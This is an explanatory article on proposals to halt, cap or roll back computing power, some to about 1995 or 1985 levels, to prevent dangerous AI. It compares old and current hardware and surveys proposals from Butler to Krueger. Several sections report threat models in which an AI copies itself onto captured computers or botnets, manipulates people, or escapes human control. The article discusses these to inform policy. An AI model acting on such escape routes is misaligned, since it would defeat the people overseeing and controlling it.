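# Returning computing to its 1995 level to stop dangerous AI: the proposals and whether they could work

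## What would it mean to hold computing at its 1995 level?

Holding computing at its 1995 level would mean limiting the world's computers so that nobody could use more computing power than people had in 1995. It is one of a group of proposals that go further than pausing AI research, by stopping the production of faster computers or taking existing ones away. The year 1995 is only a convenient benchmark, since the proposals that specify how far back to go name 1985, 1990, or a return of about a decade.

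People who want such limits fear that companies will build superintelligence (AI that surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) before anyone knows how to control it, and that it could then kill or disempower humanity. They want to limit computers because today's AI needs so many of them.

### Compute, training and inference

Compute is the amount of calculation that a computer system can do, or has done. Engineers count it in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 3.7 by 0.52. A computer's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s.

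A current AI model consists of weights, billions of numbers that together determine its output for a given input. Training is the computation that produces those numbers from data. For a language model, the computer takes a passage of text, has the model predict the next word, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over hundreds of billions of words or more. Inference is running the trained model, as happens each time a chatbot answers a question. The finished weights are stored as a file that anyone who has it can copy.

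To predict one token (a word or a piece of one), the computer uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition, so inference takes roughly 2 FLOP per weight per token. Training also requires working out the corrections, which takes about 4 more, for a total of roughly 6 FLOP per weight per token. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training needed about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10^23 FLOP (a 3 followed by 23 zeros).

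GPT-3 also illustrates why AI ability has grown with compute. It had much the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but over a hundred times as many weights. After seeing a few examples, it could translate, answer questions and do small sums, which GPT-2 did badly or not at all. OpenAI researchers reported the same year that the prediction error of language models falls smoothly as compute grows, and AI companies have bought more computers on that basis.

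AI has advanced through algorithmic progress as well as more compute. Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same ability with less compute. Researchers would still know what they have learned since 1995 if hardware were limited. How much the newer methods could do on old machines is a separate question.

### The computers of 1995

The typical new desktop changed during 1995. *Blast from the Past* (Thurrott, 2011) reprints a buyer's guide that Thurrott had apparently written by January 1995. He recommended a machine with a 66 MHz Intel 486DX2 processor (66 million clock ticks per second), 8 megabytes of memory and a hard disk of 420 to 540 megabytes, for $1,100 to $1,500. Computers with the newer 90 MHz Pentium cost $3,000 or more, and he thought nobody needed one at home. In March, Intel (1995) released a 120 MHz Pentium and projected that the 100 MHz version would become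 the mainstream processor in desktops under $2,000 in the second half of the year. Excluding clearance stock, the British prices in DOS Days' *Typical PCs Each Year* run from £699 for a 486 with 4 megabytes of memory to £2,594 for a 120 MHz Pentium with 16 megabytes and a 1-gigabyte disk.

The machines already in people's homes were older. In May and June 1995, pollsters asked Americans about their computers for Times Mirror Center's *Technology and On-Line Use 1995 Topline* (1995). Among users of IBM-type machines, 40 per cent had a 486, 24 per cent the older 386, and only 7 per cent a Pentium. The most common modem speed that owners could name was 14,400 bits per second, though nearly half did not know theirs. A mid-sized language model today, with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, would fill about 260 of Thurrott's larger disks and take two and a half years to download over such a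 modem.

The leading process node, or generation of chip manufacturing, in 1995 was 0.35 micron. Later nodes fit more and faster circuits on a chip. Intel described its 120 MHz Pentium as the first microprocessor made in volume at 0.35 micron, and a trade article, *Pentium is First CPU to Reach 0.35 Micron*, also put it first. Today's AI chips come from nodes that manufacturers label 5 nanometres (0.005 micron) or less. These labels no longer measure any one part of the circuit, so transistor counts are a better guide. A Pentium of that time had about 3.3 million transistors, while the Nvidia chip in the table below has 80 billion.

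Supercomputers were far faster than ordinary computers. In *TOP500 Supercomputer Sites*, Dongarra, Meuer and Strohmaier (1995) listed the 500 most powerful commercially available systems known to them in November 1995. The fastest was the Numerical Wind Tunnel, which Fujitsu had developed with Japan's National Aerospace Laboratory. It reached 170 billion FLOP/s on Linpack, a standard test in which the computer solves a large system of linear equations, and had a theoretical peak of 235.79 billion (TOP500, 1995). The 170 billion figure is not disputed, but sources differ on how many processors the machine had. The ranking lists 140, TOP500's *No. 1 system in November 1993 and November 1994 to December 1995* gives 167, and Fujitsu (2013) gives 166. The theoretical peak fits 140, because *Numerical Wind Tunnel*, a technical description, gives a peak of about 1.7 billion FLOP/s per processor.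 The ten fastest machines in the ranking together reached about 10^12 FLOP/s.

The table's present-day chip is Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022. AI chips are processors built for the parallel arithmetic that AI needs, and they are used almost entirely in data centres. Newer ones do more than twice as much computation, but analysts still commonly count AI compute in H100s. The table's data centre is Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI opened in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 with 100,000 H100s. It has grown since then, and larger sites now exist.

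| | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop with a 100 MHz Pentium, 1995 | about 10^8 | 8 megabytes |
| Numerical Wind Tunnel, 1995 | 2.4 × 10^11 (1.7 × 10^11 on Linpack) | 44.5 gigabytes |
| One Nvidia H100 | about 10^15 | 80 gigabytes |
| Colossus as it opened, 2024 | about 10^20 | 8 million gigabytes |

The desktop figure assumes one operation per clock tick, which real programs seldom reached. At these speeds, the Numerical Wind Tunnel would need seventy minutes to do one second of an H100's work, and the Pentium would need nearly four months. This comparison somewhat overstates the H100's lead, because AI chips reach their highest speeds with 16-bit numbers, which are less precise than the 64-bit numbers used in the supercomputer ranking. At 64 bits the H100 peaks at about 67 trillion FLOP/s, and its lead over the Numerical Wind Tunnel shrinks from about 4,200 times to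 about 280.

### What people did with them

Many Americans already used computers in 1995. According to Times Mirror Center's *Americans Going Online…Explosive Growth, Uncertain Destinations* (1995), 36 per cent of households had one, and 54 per cent of Americans used one at home, at work or at school. Of those who used their home computer at least every few weeks, 86 per cent did word processing, 74 per cent played games and 58 per cent kept household or financial records. Even some of the budget machines on the DOS Days page came with Microsoft's word processor, spreadsheet and database. Of the people who went online, 53 per cent sent or received email at least once a week.

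In 1995, only 3 per cent of Americans had ever used the Web, and 42 per cent had never heard of the Internet or were not sure what it was. The choice of year matters because this changed so fast. The Pew Research Center (1996) found that, among people who went online, the share who had used the Web rose from 21 per cent in 1995 to 73 per cent in October 1996.

The supercomputers belonged mostly to governments, universities and large companies. Owners listed in the TOP500 ranking included weather services in Britain, Japan and Canada, the American nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Sandia, Ford, Phillips Petroleum, and the American and British signals intelligence agencies.

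In 1995, AI could do a few narrow things. Neural networks read handwritten digits, dictation programs took down speech if the speaker paused between words, and chess programs were close to the level of the world champion. No program could hold an open conversation or write software from a plain description. At a panel in May 1996, published as Issues in Science and Technology's *The Future of Computing and Telecommunications* (1997), Edward Feigenbaum, then chief scientist of the US Air Force, said researchers had put only tiny amounts of knowledge into expert systems, programs that reason within one specialised area. He compared these to single lampposts in a dark world. He proposed building a vast store of machine-usable knowledge, to which many people would contribute over a network. Language models later got much of their knowledge from what people had put on the Web, but they got it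 through training, on a scale that no computer of 1996 could have managed.

### Halt, cap and rollback

The moderator of that panel asked whether computing might slow down in the next ten years. Raj Reddy, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, answered, "We have absolutely no control over the pace of innovation." Anyone who wants to limit computing has to reject that view, but the limits can be more or less drastic.

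A halt stops new advances but leaves existing technology in use. The owner of an H100 could keep using it, but Nvidia could not release a faster chip. Chip factories might still make more H100s every month, so the world's total compute would keep rising unless the halt also covered production.

A cap is a legal limit on the compute that anyone may use or own. A limit of 10^24 FLOP on any one training run would not affect any laptop, but a low enough limit on ownership would apply to the computers people have at home.

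A rollback removes existing computers or chip factories to return the world to an earlier level of computing. Holding computing at its 1995 level would require a rollback, because one H100 is faster than the fastest machine of 1995. It would then take a cap or a halt to keep computing from growing back. People who support a halt need not support a rollback, since a halt at today's level would leave existing supercomputers such as Colossus running.

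### Chip, machine or world?

"The 1995 level" could mean a limit on the speed of each chip, the power of each machine or the world's total compute. These limits would permit very different things.

If the limit applies to chips, fabs could make nothing finer than 0.35 micron and no processor faster than the best of 1995. This would make large AI systems expensive but would not cap their size, because engineers could still join many slow processors together, as they did at the time. Intel's XP/S140 at Sandia, the second machine in the 1995 ranking, had 3,680 processors and a peak of 184 billion FLOP/s. Each processor therefore contributed 50 million FLOP/s, half the peak of a 100 MHz Pentium. On paper, ten million of those Pentiums would match one H100. The wiring, electricity and cost would be formidable, but Intel estimated that about 60 million PCs were sold worldwide in 1995, so ten million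 processors would be only a sixth of one year's supply.

A limit on the speed of each machine leaves a different gap, because many machines can work together. A ceiling of 170 billion FLOP/s, the speed of the Numerical Wind Tunnel, would outlaw a current smartphone, whose graphics processor alone is several times as fast. But 600 million machines just under the ceiling would together equal Colossus, and regulators would have to decide when computers on a network count as one machine. The 1995 level is also ambiguous, because the Numerical Wind Tunnel was about 1,700 times as fast as a Pentium desktop. A ceiling at the desktop's speed would ban the supercomputers that people had in 1995.

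The strictest reading limits the world's total computing power. If all 60 million PCs sold in 1995 had contained a 100 MHz Pentium, their combined peak would have been 6 × 10^15 FLOP/s, equal to that of six H100s. The PCs already in use were several times more numerous but mostly slower, so a few dozen H100s is a generous estimate for all the personal computers on Earth that year. This limit could allow modern chips, provided there were very few of them. It would also need a limit on each machine, because a government or company that gathered the whole allowance in one room would have something nobody had in 1995, when the same compute was spread across separate desks and connected at best by modem. Someone would also have to divide up the allowance. Thirty H100s shared equally among eight billion people would give each person about 4 million FLOP/s, or 4 per cent of one Pentium.

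## Who has proposed halting or reversing computing, and why?

### Early calls to give machines up

In June 1863, long before anyone had built an electronic computer, Samuel Butler proposed destroying every machine. Butler, an English writer who was then farming sheep in New Zealand, made the proposal in a letter to *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, under the pen name Cellarius. He applied Charles Darwin's recently published theory of evolution to machines. They were improving much faster than animals or plants ever had, and more and more people spent their lives tending them, so he expected machines to end up ruling humanity. He wrote that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed" against them. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this, but *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) cites the letter as possibly the earliest response to the danger.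 The paper surveys proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of tasks.

In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler replaced total destruction with a cut-off date. A professor persuades the people of an imaginary country that machines will supplant them, and they destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years and forbid further invention. They choose this limit after years of arguing over a type of mangle used by washerwomen, which is just recent enough to be destroyed. Holding computing at its 1995 level would likewise require a rollback to a chosen date and then a halt.

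The next well-known call came from Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in Wired magazine in April 2000. He feared that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics (in which he included AI) might copy themselves and spread beyond anyone's control. He considered defences, such as a shield of tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous ones, but thought the shield might itself attack living things. The only alternative he saw was what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

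Joy wanted to restrict research, so he set no level for computers and no date to return to. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that the inventor Ray Kurzweil rejected this as too broad and supported only "fine-grained relinquishment", which would ban some dangerous uses of a technology and let general work continue. Either version would require stopping people from learning or sharing particular ideas.

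### Controlling chips like bomb fuel

Anthony Berglas thought this could not be done and proposed controlling the hardware instead. In his essay *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)* (2008), he called for a ban on making faster computer chips. He kept revising the essay until at least January 2012.

Berglas feared that a program about as good at programming as people are could improve a copy of itself, that the copy could make a better one, and that the process would speed up. He thought natural selection would then favour whichever AI was best at gaining power. Such an AI could copy itself onto any computer it captured, so it would not need children or companions, and Berglas saw no reason for it to leave resources to humans. He did not think people could switch it off, because it might belong to another government or be running on a botnet, a network of other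 people's computers that someone has secretly taken over. He also expected that if one team kept its AI locked up, a less careful team would soon build another.

Berglas then asked what governments could control. He compared AI software to the apple in the Garden of Eden, which nobody can put back on the tree. Once researchers were close, he thought, a small team of clever programmers anywhere could finish the work. He also expected the missing ideas to be few, and argued this from DNA. The human genome holds about 700 megabytes of information. He guessed that a tenth of this concerns intelligence, and assumed that 1.5 per cent of it encodes genes and that 1 per cent of the gene-coding part differs between humans and chimpanzees. Multiplying these figures gives about 0.01 megabytes for the difference between a chimpanzee's mind and a human's. The calculation is very rough, partly because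 it leaves out most of the DNA that controls when genes are active. But it shows why he had no hope of containing the software, since a program that short would be easy to hide and could appear suddenly.

Chips, however, can't be made in a garage, because they require large investments, ultra-pure silicon, extremely precise machinery and big teams of specialists. Berglas therefore wanted governments to treat chips as they treat nuclear fuel. Anyone with enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium can build an atomic bomb relatively easily, and he thought humanity had survived because the fuel is so hard to make. He thought people would reject even a safe, cheap car that ran on plutonium, because they would not want plutonium spread through society, and that they should feel the same about fast processors.

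Others have made the same argument. A forum post, *Bring “Ban faster SIMD semiconductors” into the Overton window*, proposes a ban on faster SIMD chips, which apply one instruction to many pieces of data at once, and calls them the enriched uranium of AI. It also notes that scientific research took less than a tenth of the Manhattan Project's budget. Gwern Branwen, a writer on technology, argued in 2012 that progress in chips depends on a few expensive factories. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he thought their small number and high cost made the factories easy to regulate and impossible to build in secret.

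Berglas recognised that a ban on faster chips might not be enough. He believed that AI was held back by software and rarely by hardware, so the computers already in use might be able to run a dangerous AI once somebody worked out how to write it. To estimate how close they were, he used speech recognition, which a desktop could then do almost as well as a person. The brain areas that understand speech take up well over one ten-thousandth of the brain's volume, so a computer ten thousand times as fast as a desktop should at least match the whole brain. He thought engineers could soon build one. Ideally, he wanted governments to reduce the power of new processors and destroy existing ones as well.

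Berglas suggested limiting computers to a 10 MHz processor and 1 megabyte of memory, which he described as about the power of an ordinary desktop in 1990. The machine Thurrott recommended at the start of 1995 had eight times the memory and more than six times the clock speed. Berglas put his limit at a thousandth of the power of the computers of his own day, so by his estimate it would take about ten million such machines to match one brain. He thought they would still run nearly everything useful except games with elaborate graphics, because word processors, spreadsheets, databases, email and the Web all dated from the 1980s and later hardware had mostly allowed software to be slower. He was wrong about the Web, which Tim Berners-Lee built in 1990.

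Berglas hoped only to delay the end of humanity by "a few decades or centuries". Researchers could use that time to work on AI that is friendly to people, though he called that idea probably wishful thinking. He knew that some readers might accept machines as the next step in evolution, and answered that he had two small daughters whom AI would kill.

He later gave up the plan. According to a footnote in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, based on a personal communication, he no longer believed anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent AGI. The footnote does not give his reasons or indicate that he had stopped fearing AI.

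Sotala and Yampolskiy, who discuss restricting hardware together with outlawing AGI research, also conclude that giving up the technology is not a viable approach. They argue that it has the same problems as regulating AI, but worse. One country that refused to take part could cause a catastrophe, and each country would be tempted to break the agreement because the first to build AGI might gain an immense military and economic advantage. They add that no general, multi-use technology similar to AGI has been given up for good, and that no theory suggests AGI would be different.

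This is a serious objection, but they wrote it before AI companies began training their models in enormous data centres. They say that AGI needs much less infrastructure than nuclear weapons and is much harder to detect, which was a reasonable view in 2014 but does not describe Colossus. They also report the complaint that nobody can draw a clear line between AGI and narrower AI, so regulators would not know what to forbid. A limit on hardware largely avoids this problem, because an inspector can measure a chip's speed without deciding whether a program counts as intelligent. It does not solve the problem of countries that refuse to take part.

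### A ceiling that falls over time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known person to have called for strict limits on compute. He changed his mind in the opposite direction from Berglas. In the 2000s he wanted to build a friendly AI first, so that it could stop others from building dangerous ones. In a 2016 Scientific American interview with John Horgan, he said he doubted that any law could delay AI for long.

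In March 2023 Yudkowsky published an article in *Time* magazine titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. An open letter had just asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months, and he did not sign it because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted governments to shut down all large training runs and all large clusters of graphics processors, the main AI chips. He also called for a legal ceiling on the compute anyone may use to train an AI, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces.

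He argued that researchers do not know how to make a superintelligence care about people, or how to tell what is going on inside existing models. He expected everyone on Earth to die if a company built a superintelligence without that knowledge. He thought the moratorium should be worldwide and have no end date. AI had taken more than sixty years to reach its current abilities, and he thought making superintelligence safe could easily take at least half as long. He wanted governments to track every graphics processor sold and be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike, even at the risk of war.

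The article does not necessarily contradict the interview, since he could want a ban and still doubt that it would happen. But he was now asking governments to pass laws that he had once expected to achieve little.

Yudkowsky's ceiling on training compute would fall over time to offset algorithmic progress, but he named no year to return to. Suppose the ceiling started at 10^24 FLOP per training run, about three times what GPT-3 needed, and better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year. Governments would then have to halve the ceiling every year to keep new models from becoming more capable. After about 17 years, it would fall to about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, which is what the fastest computer of 1995, the Numerical Wind Tunnel, could have done in a year at its theoretical peak. The starting level and the rate are invented for this example, but a falling ceiling could in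 time reach the compute of 1995 without anyone choosing that date.

At first, the ceiling would affect only companies with large data centres. After those 17 years, one H100 running at its peak could reach the ceiling in about two hours. Governments would then need to control individual chips as well as data centres to enforce it.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-author of his 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, already propose limiting how many AI chips a person may own. In *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, on the book's website, they suggest making it illegal for individuals to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s, along with a ban on research. They argue for a low limit because setting it too low would hold up a few people's interesting projects, while setting it too high would lead to everyone's death. Nine H100s would cost at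 least $270,000, so the rule would affect very few people. They also warn that AI will not always need so much compute.

The limit is still extremely high by 1995 standards. Eight H100s have a higher peak speed than all the PCs sold that year combined. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, another page on the website, also rejects a general rollback and denies any wish to burn all technology out of hatred for it. It suggests that better ways to check what data centres are doing would allow more AI services to continue, and that AI chips could have switches that let regulators turn them off quickly.

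### The home computers of 1985

The modern proposal that goes back furthest, to 1985, comes from Josh Cogliati, a little-known blogger. *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans or ?* (Cogliati, 2025) lists several options for humanity. One is to use only very weak computers, such as an Atari 520ST or a Macintosh with 512 kilobytes of memory, both mid-range machines in 1985. He thinks these would almost certainly be safe, based on his own estimates of how little memory an AI would need to escape human control. The other options include letting AI take over, and banning only very powerful computers in the hope that AGI needs them.

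Cogliati writes that he does not know what humanity should do, and he does not firmly recommend returning to the 1985 level. He was a little surprised when someone who was not a computer scientist chose that level when asked. But he would gladly trade his own computer, which has 24 gigabytes of memory, for one with 512 kilobytes and a modem if that were what it took to remove the danger from AI and nuclear bombs. He compares current AI research to experimenting with 15,000 volts when people understand so little that they should be using five.

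Cogliati's earlier draft, *Thoughts on hardware limits to prevent AGI*, explains his approach. Engineers who handle uranium use the science of criticality safety to calculate how much they can put in one place before a chain reaction starts. Cogliati noticed that computing has no equivalent, because nobody can work out from a machine's speed and memory whether a program running on it could become a dangerous AGI. Like Berglas, he expects the program itself to be small, and guesses that 64 kilobytes of code would be enough to train and run a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. He therefore prefers to limit the machine. Safety engineers would call this an engineering control, because it makes the accident physically impossible, whereas rules about which programs people may run are an administrative control and depend on people obeying them.

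This draft also comes closest to proposing a 1995 level. Cogliati considers the Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer with 8 megabytes of memory and a speed of 160 million FLOP/s, reasonably safe, mainly because people have had that much computing power for decades without creating AGI. He says that desktops of the late 1990s were about as powerful, and that factories could make such desktops at 0.35 micron, the leading process node of 1995. The Cray-1 has as much memory as Thurrott's recommended PC and is less than twice as fast as a 100 MHz Pentium.

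Cogliati suspects that the legal limit should be at least a thousand times lower than the level he considers safe, because people could get around a limit on each machine by connecting many machines that obey it. He does not apply this safety factor to the Cray-1, but doing so would give a limit of 160,000 FLOP/s per machine. That is only about six times his figure for a Commodore 64, a home computer released in 1982. A government that accepted both his safe level and his safety factor would have to take computing back much further than 1995.

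Cogliati would phase in the ban, since an immediate one would throw the world into chaos. He calls Yudkowsky's suggestion of closing large clusters a good first step, but thinks people could get around a ban on graphics processors alone by joining ordinary processors together. Factories would have to stop making powerful chips, and governments would have to remove the existing ones. He thinks stopping production would be easier because the manufacturing equipment is so specialised, while trying to collect existing computers might just create a black market. He also admits that people would be giving up useful computing power, some of which could help with other dangers such as climate change.

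### Undoing about a decade

David Krueger would reverse much less, and he is more prominent. He is a professor at the University of Montreal who helped found the British government's AI Safety Institute, and he started the 2023 statement in which leading researchers and company heads called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. He now runs Evitable, a non-profit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. In January 2026, his *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026) called for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. He expected AI to surpass humans at everything within roughly five years and thought human extinction could be more likely than not.

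Krueger explained his reasons in two interviews, published in Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*. Some are technical. Researchers have worked for over a decade on giving AI the right goals, testing whether it is safe and understanding how it makes decisions, and he says they have no plan that would be sure to succeed even with unlimited money. But he thinks competition may be the deeper problem. A company that lets AI make its decisions will beat one that waits for people to make them, and the same applies to countries. The winning owners may have more money, but their AI will decide how to spend it. People could therefore lose control of the economy and the state without any machine rebelling. Solving the technical problems would not be enough to prevent this, so Krueger wants time to work on the social ones as well.

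In April 2026, Krueger (2026), in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, called on governments to gain time by getting rid of AI chips and the factories that make them. This goes further than the moratorium on building data centres that the American senator Bernie Sanders wants, because it would remove existing equipment. Krueger suggests that governments compensate the companies and buy back any missing chips at well above their value. The United States and China would have to lead, and each country would need ways to check on the others.

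Krueger presents this as a way to avoid two bad futures. In the first, which he calls "let it rip", people use AI as they like and hope that it turns out well. In the second, "lock it down", governments watch what everyone does with their computers. Mattila asked him whether the law could simply require a human to approve important decisions. Krueger replied that enforcing such a rule would take unprecedented surveillance, because AI is software that people can run on their own computers. He also expects a free copy of any new kind of AI to appear within about a year. If governments removed the chips instead, they could leave personal computers alone. The chips are easier to find because most are in data centres that need a great deal of power and cooling.

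Krueger dates this idea to 2023, when he realised the implications of AI progress depending on huge investments in hardware. Berglas had to worry about every desktop because he thought that AI needed only a clever program. Krueger can target far fewer machines, as long as dangerous AI still needs large amounts of compute.

In his April proposal, he argues that undoing a decade of progress in AI hardware would take little from consumers except AI itself, since phones and laptops have not improved much recently. A reader noted that he seemed to expect phones and laptops to stay in production, and asked whether he wanted to close TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips. TSMC makes the processors for the latest phones with much the same advanced equipment as AI chips. If governments removed that equipment, people could keep the phones they had, but new ones would have to use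 older kinds of chip.

Reversing computing by a decade would also leave it far above its 1995 level. In 2016 Nvidia released the P100, which peaks at about 21 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, roughly a fiftieth of an H100's peak. With the 64-bit numbers used to rank supercomputers, it reaches about 5 trillion, or twenty times the peak of the Numerical Wind Tunnel.

Mattila, who is sceptical of both AI doom and state power, objects that controls on AI would give governments extraordinary authority over information and private business. He thinks that anyone who wants such controls must first show that a catastrophe is plausible. Krueger answers that waiting could lead to something worse. If dangerous AI gradually becomes cheaper to build, governments may slide into mass surveillance to stop it, and if a disaster takes them by surprise, they may bomb data centres.

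Krueger concedes that the effort is bound to miss some chips and that models keep getting more powerful, so each year of delay makes it more likely that someone could build a dangerous AI with the remaining chips. This is a reason to act early, but it is also a weakness in his plan. He also accepts that governments might have to watch people who had worked in the chip industry. That is far less than watching everyone, but it would be enough only if the remaining chips were too few to build a dangerous AI.

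### How the proposals compare

No known published proposal names 1995. The closest is Cogliati's remark about late-1990s desktops, but he did not suggest 1995 as a limit. Berglas and Cogliati, both little-known authors, gave the explicit early dates, but neither firmly supports going back that far, since Berglas gave up his plan and Cogliati never settled on one.

The better-known figures ask for a halt, a cap or a smaller reversal. Yudkowsky and Krueger target the data centres that AI companies use today and would leave most people's computers alone. Draft treaties would limit training runs, and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has suggested temporarily cutting the world's available compute. Berglas and Cogliati went back further because they doubted that AI would keep needing so much hardware. They looked for a computer too weak to be dangerous even if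 it ran a much better program that nobody knows of yet.

| Author | Date | Level | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, in *Erewhon* (fiction) | 1872 | Nothing invented in the previous 271 years | Permanent |
| Joy | 2000 | No level for computers; limits on dangerous research | Not stated |
| Berglas (later abandoned) | 2008, revised 2012 | No faster chips; ideally 10 MHz and 1 megabyte, about a 1990 desktop | Decades or centuries |
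| Yudkowsky | 2023 | No large clusters; a falling ceiling on training compute | Indefinite, perhaps 30 years or more |
| Cogliati (as one option) | 2025 | Mid-range home computers of 1985 | Not stated |
| Krueger | 2026 | No AI chips or advanced chip factories; about a decade back | Until people have solved the technical and social problems |

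## Would computers of 1995 be too weak for dangerous AI?

Computers of 1995 would be far too weak to train a dangerous AI with the methods companies use today. Better methods might reduce the compute needed for training, but nobody knows by how much. Running a finished model takes much less compute than training one, and the supercomputers of 1995 could run some of today's models.

### Training GPT-4 on old machines

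OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without saying how much compute it had used to train it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that the training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Numerical Wind Tunnel, the fastest computer of 1995, reached 1.7 × 10^11 FLOP/s on the Linpack test. At that speed, training GPT-4 would take about 3.7 million years.

Real training would probably take longer. According to Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end*, training compute is the product of training time, the number of processors, their peak speed and the share of time they spend computing. Processors lose time fetching numbers from memory and exchanging results with each other. Even the most efficient models on today's hardware spend 40 per cent of their training time accessing memory.

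People have used GPT-4 for years without losing control of it, so an AI that could escape human control would presumably need more compute than GPT-4 did, if companies built it the same way.

A hundred million ordinary desktop PCs at 10^8 FLOP/s each would together do 10^16 FLOP/s, enough to train GPT-4 in about 60 years if they all worked without a break and never waited for each other. Their limited memory and slow modems would make that impossible.

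OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, but GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. A PC with 8 megabytes of memory can hold at most 4 million weights at two bytes each, so about 44,000 PCs would have to share one copy of the model. If each PC held a block of 2,000 by 2,000 weights, then for every token of text it would receive 2,000 numbers from other machines, multiply them by its block, and send 2,000 results onward. The arithmetic would take less than a tenth of a second, but the 2,000 numbers fill 4,000 bytes, which a 14,400-bit-per-second modem takes 2.2 seconds to carry, even if it sends and receives at the same time. Training would also require working out corrections to the weights, which takes another exchange of the same size.

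The processors would therefore be idle about 95 per cent of the time, and the 60 years would become more than a thousand. Even this estimate is optimistic, because each PC would also have to store the corrections, leaving less room for weights, and a modem can call only one other machine at a time.

### The smallest computer that might be enough

These calculations apply to the way companies train models now. Nobody knows how to calculate the smallest computer that could run a human-level AI, but several people have tried to estimate it.

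Cogliati, who suggested returning to the home computers of 1985, bases his argument on memory. In *Thoughts on hardware limits to prevent AGI*, he reasons that an AI could escape human control by manipulating people, manipulating the physical world or taking over other computers. Manipulating people takes fluent language, and manipulating the world takes some ability to simulate it. He argues that neither would fit in 64 KiB (65,536 bytes), the memory of a Commodore 64. A plain list of 10,000 English words takes 75,880 bytes, and a typical person knows about 20,000. A very crude simulation of a cube of matter, with ten particles along each side, would need nine four-byte numbers for each of its 1,000 particles at both the start and the end, or 72,000 bytes in total.

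Cogliati thinks that 512 KiB would also be too little for fluent language. Language programs usually represent a word's meaning as a list of 100 or more numbers, so even at one byte per number, 512 KiB would hold only about 5,000 words. In his 2025 post, he concludes that a limit of 64 KiB would definitely prevent an AI from gaining independence and that 2 MiB (about 2.1 million bytes) very likely would. At 100 bytes per word, a vocabulary of 20,000 words would leave almost no room in 2 MiB for the program.

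Cogliati's limits cover disks as well as memory, because a program can use a disk as slow memory. A typical PC of 1995 far exceeded the 2 MiB limit. The one Thurrott recommended had a hard disk of at least 420 megabytes, about 200 times as much. The argument also works best for a computer that isn't connected to others. Viruses have been taking over other computers for decades, and Cogliati accepts that enough networked Commodore 64s might add up to an AGI.

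He is less strict when he relies on experience. He regards the Cray-1 as reasonably safe, partly because evolution has not produced general intelligence in the fruit fly, whose brain has about 50 million synapses (connections between nerve cells). A limit at the Cray-1's level would allow the desktops of 1995 but not the supercomputers. He cannot decide whether a Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap modern hobby computer that does 13.5 billion FLOP/s, is safe, and the Numerical Wind Tunnel was over twelve times as fast.

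*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) also discusses limiting an AI's memory, to about 10 Mb, but aims to keep an AGI close to human level. It considers hardware limits insufficient by themselves.

Another starting point is the human brain, which shows that a physical system of its size can be generally intelligent. Steve Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) begins with an earlier report by Joe Carlsmith, who estimated that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second, and that a computer would need 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal. Multiplied together, these estimates give a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

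Byrnes prefers the lower figures, which give 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. He argues that programmers who understood how the brain works would not need to imitate every neuron. Similarly, a laptop needs far less computation to multiply two numbers directly than to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. He would divide the estimate by perhaps 100 for this reason, though he admits he gives no justification for the number. To be safe, he uses 10^14 FLOP/s as an upper bound. That is about the speed of the graphics processor in a high-end gaming PC of 2023, and he thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that one such PC could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann.

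Other estimates are much higher. The median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s when Byrnes wrote. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used a range of 10^16 to 10^18 FLOP/s for running one AGI and a minimum of 3 × 10^30 operations for training it. The Numerical Wind Tunnel would need more than 500 billion years to perform that many operations.

| Estimate | FLOP/s to run a human-level AI | Time the Numerical Wind Tunnel would need for one second of its thought |
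|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, with his factor of 100 | 10^11 to 10^12 | 0.6 to 6 seconds |
| Byrnes, upper bound | 10^14 | 10 minutes |
| Carlsmith | 10^13 to 10^17 | 1 minute to 7 days |
| Metaculus median, 2023 | 3 × 10^17 | 20 days |
| *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* | 10^16 to 10^18 | 16 hours to 68 days |

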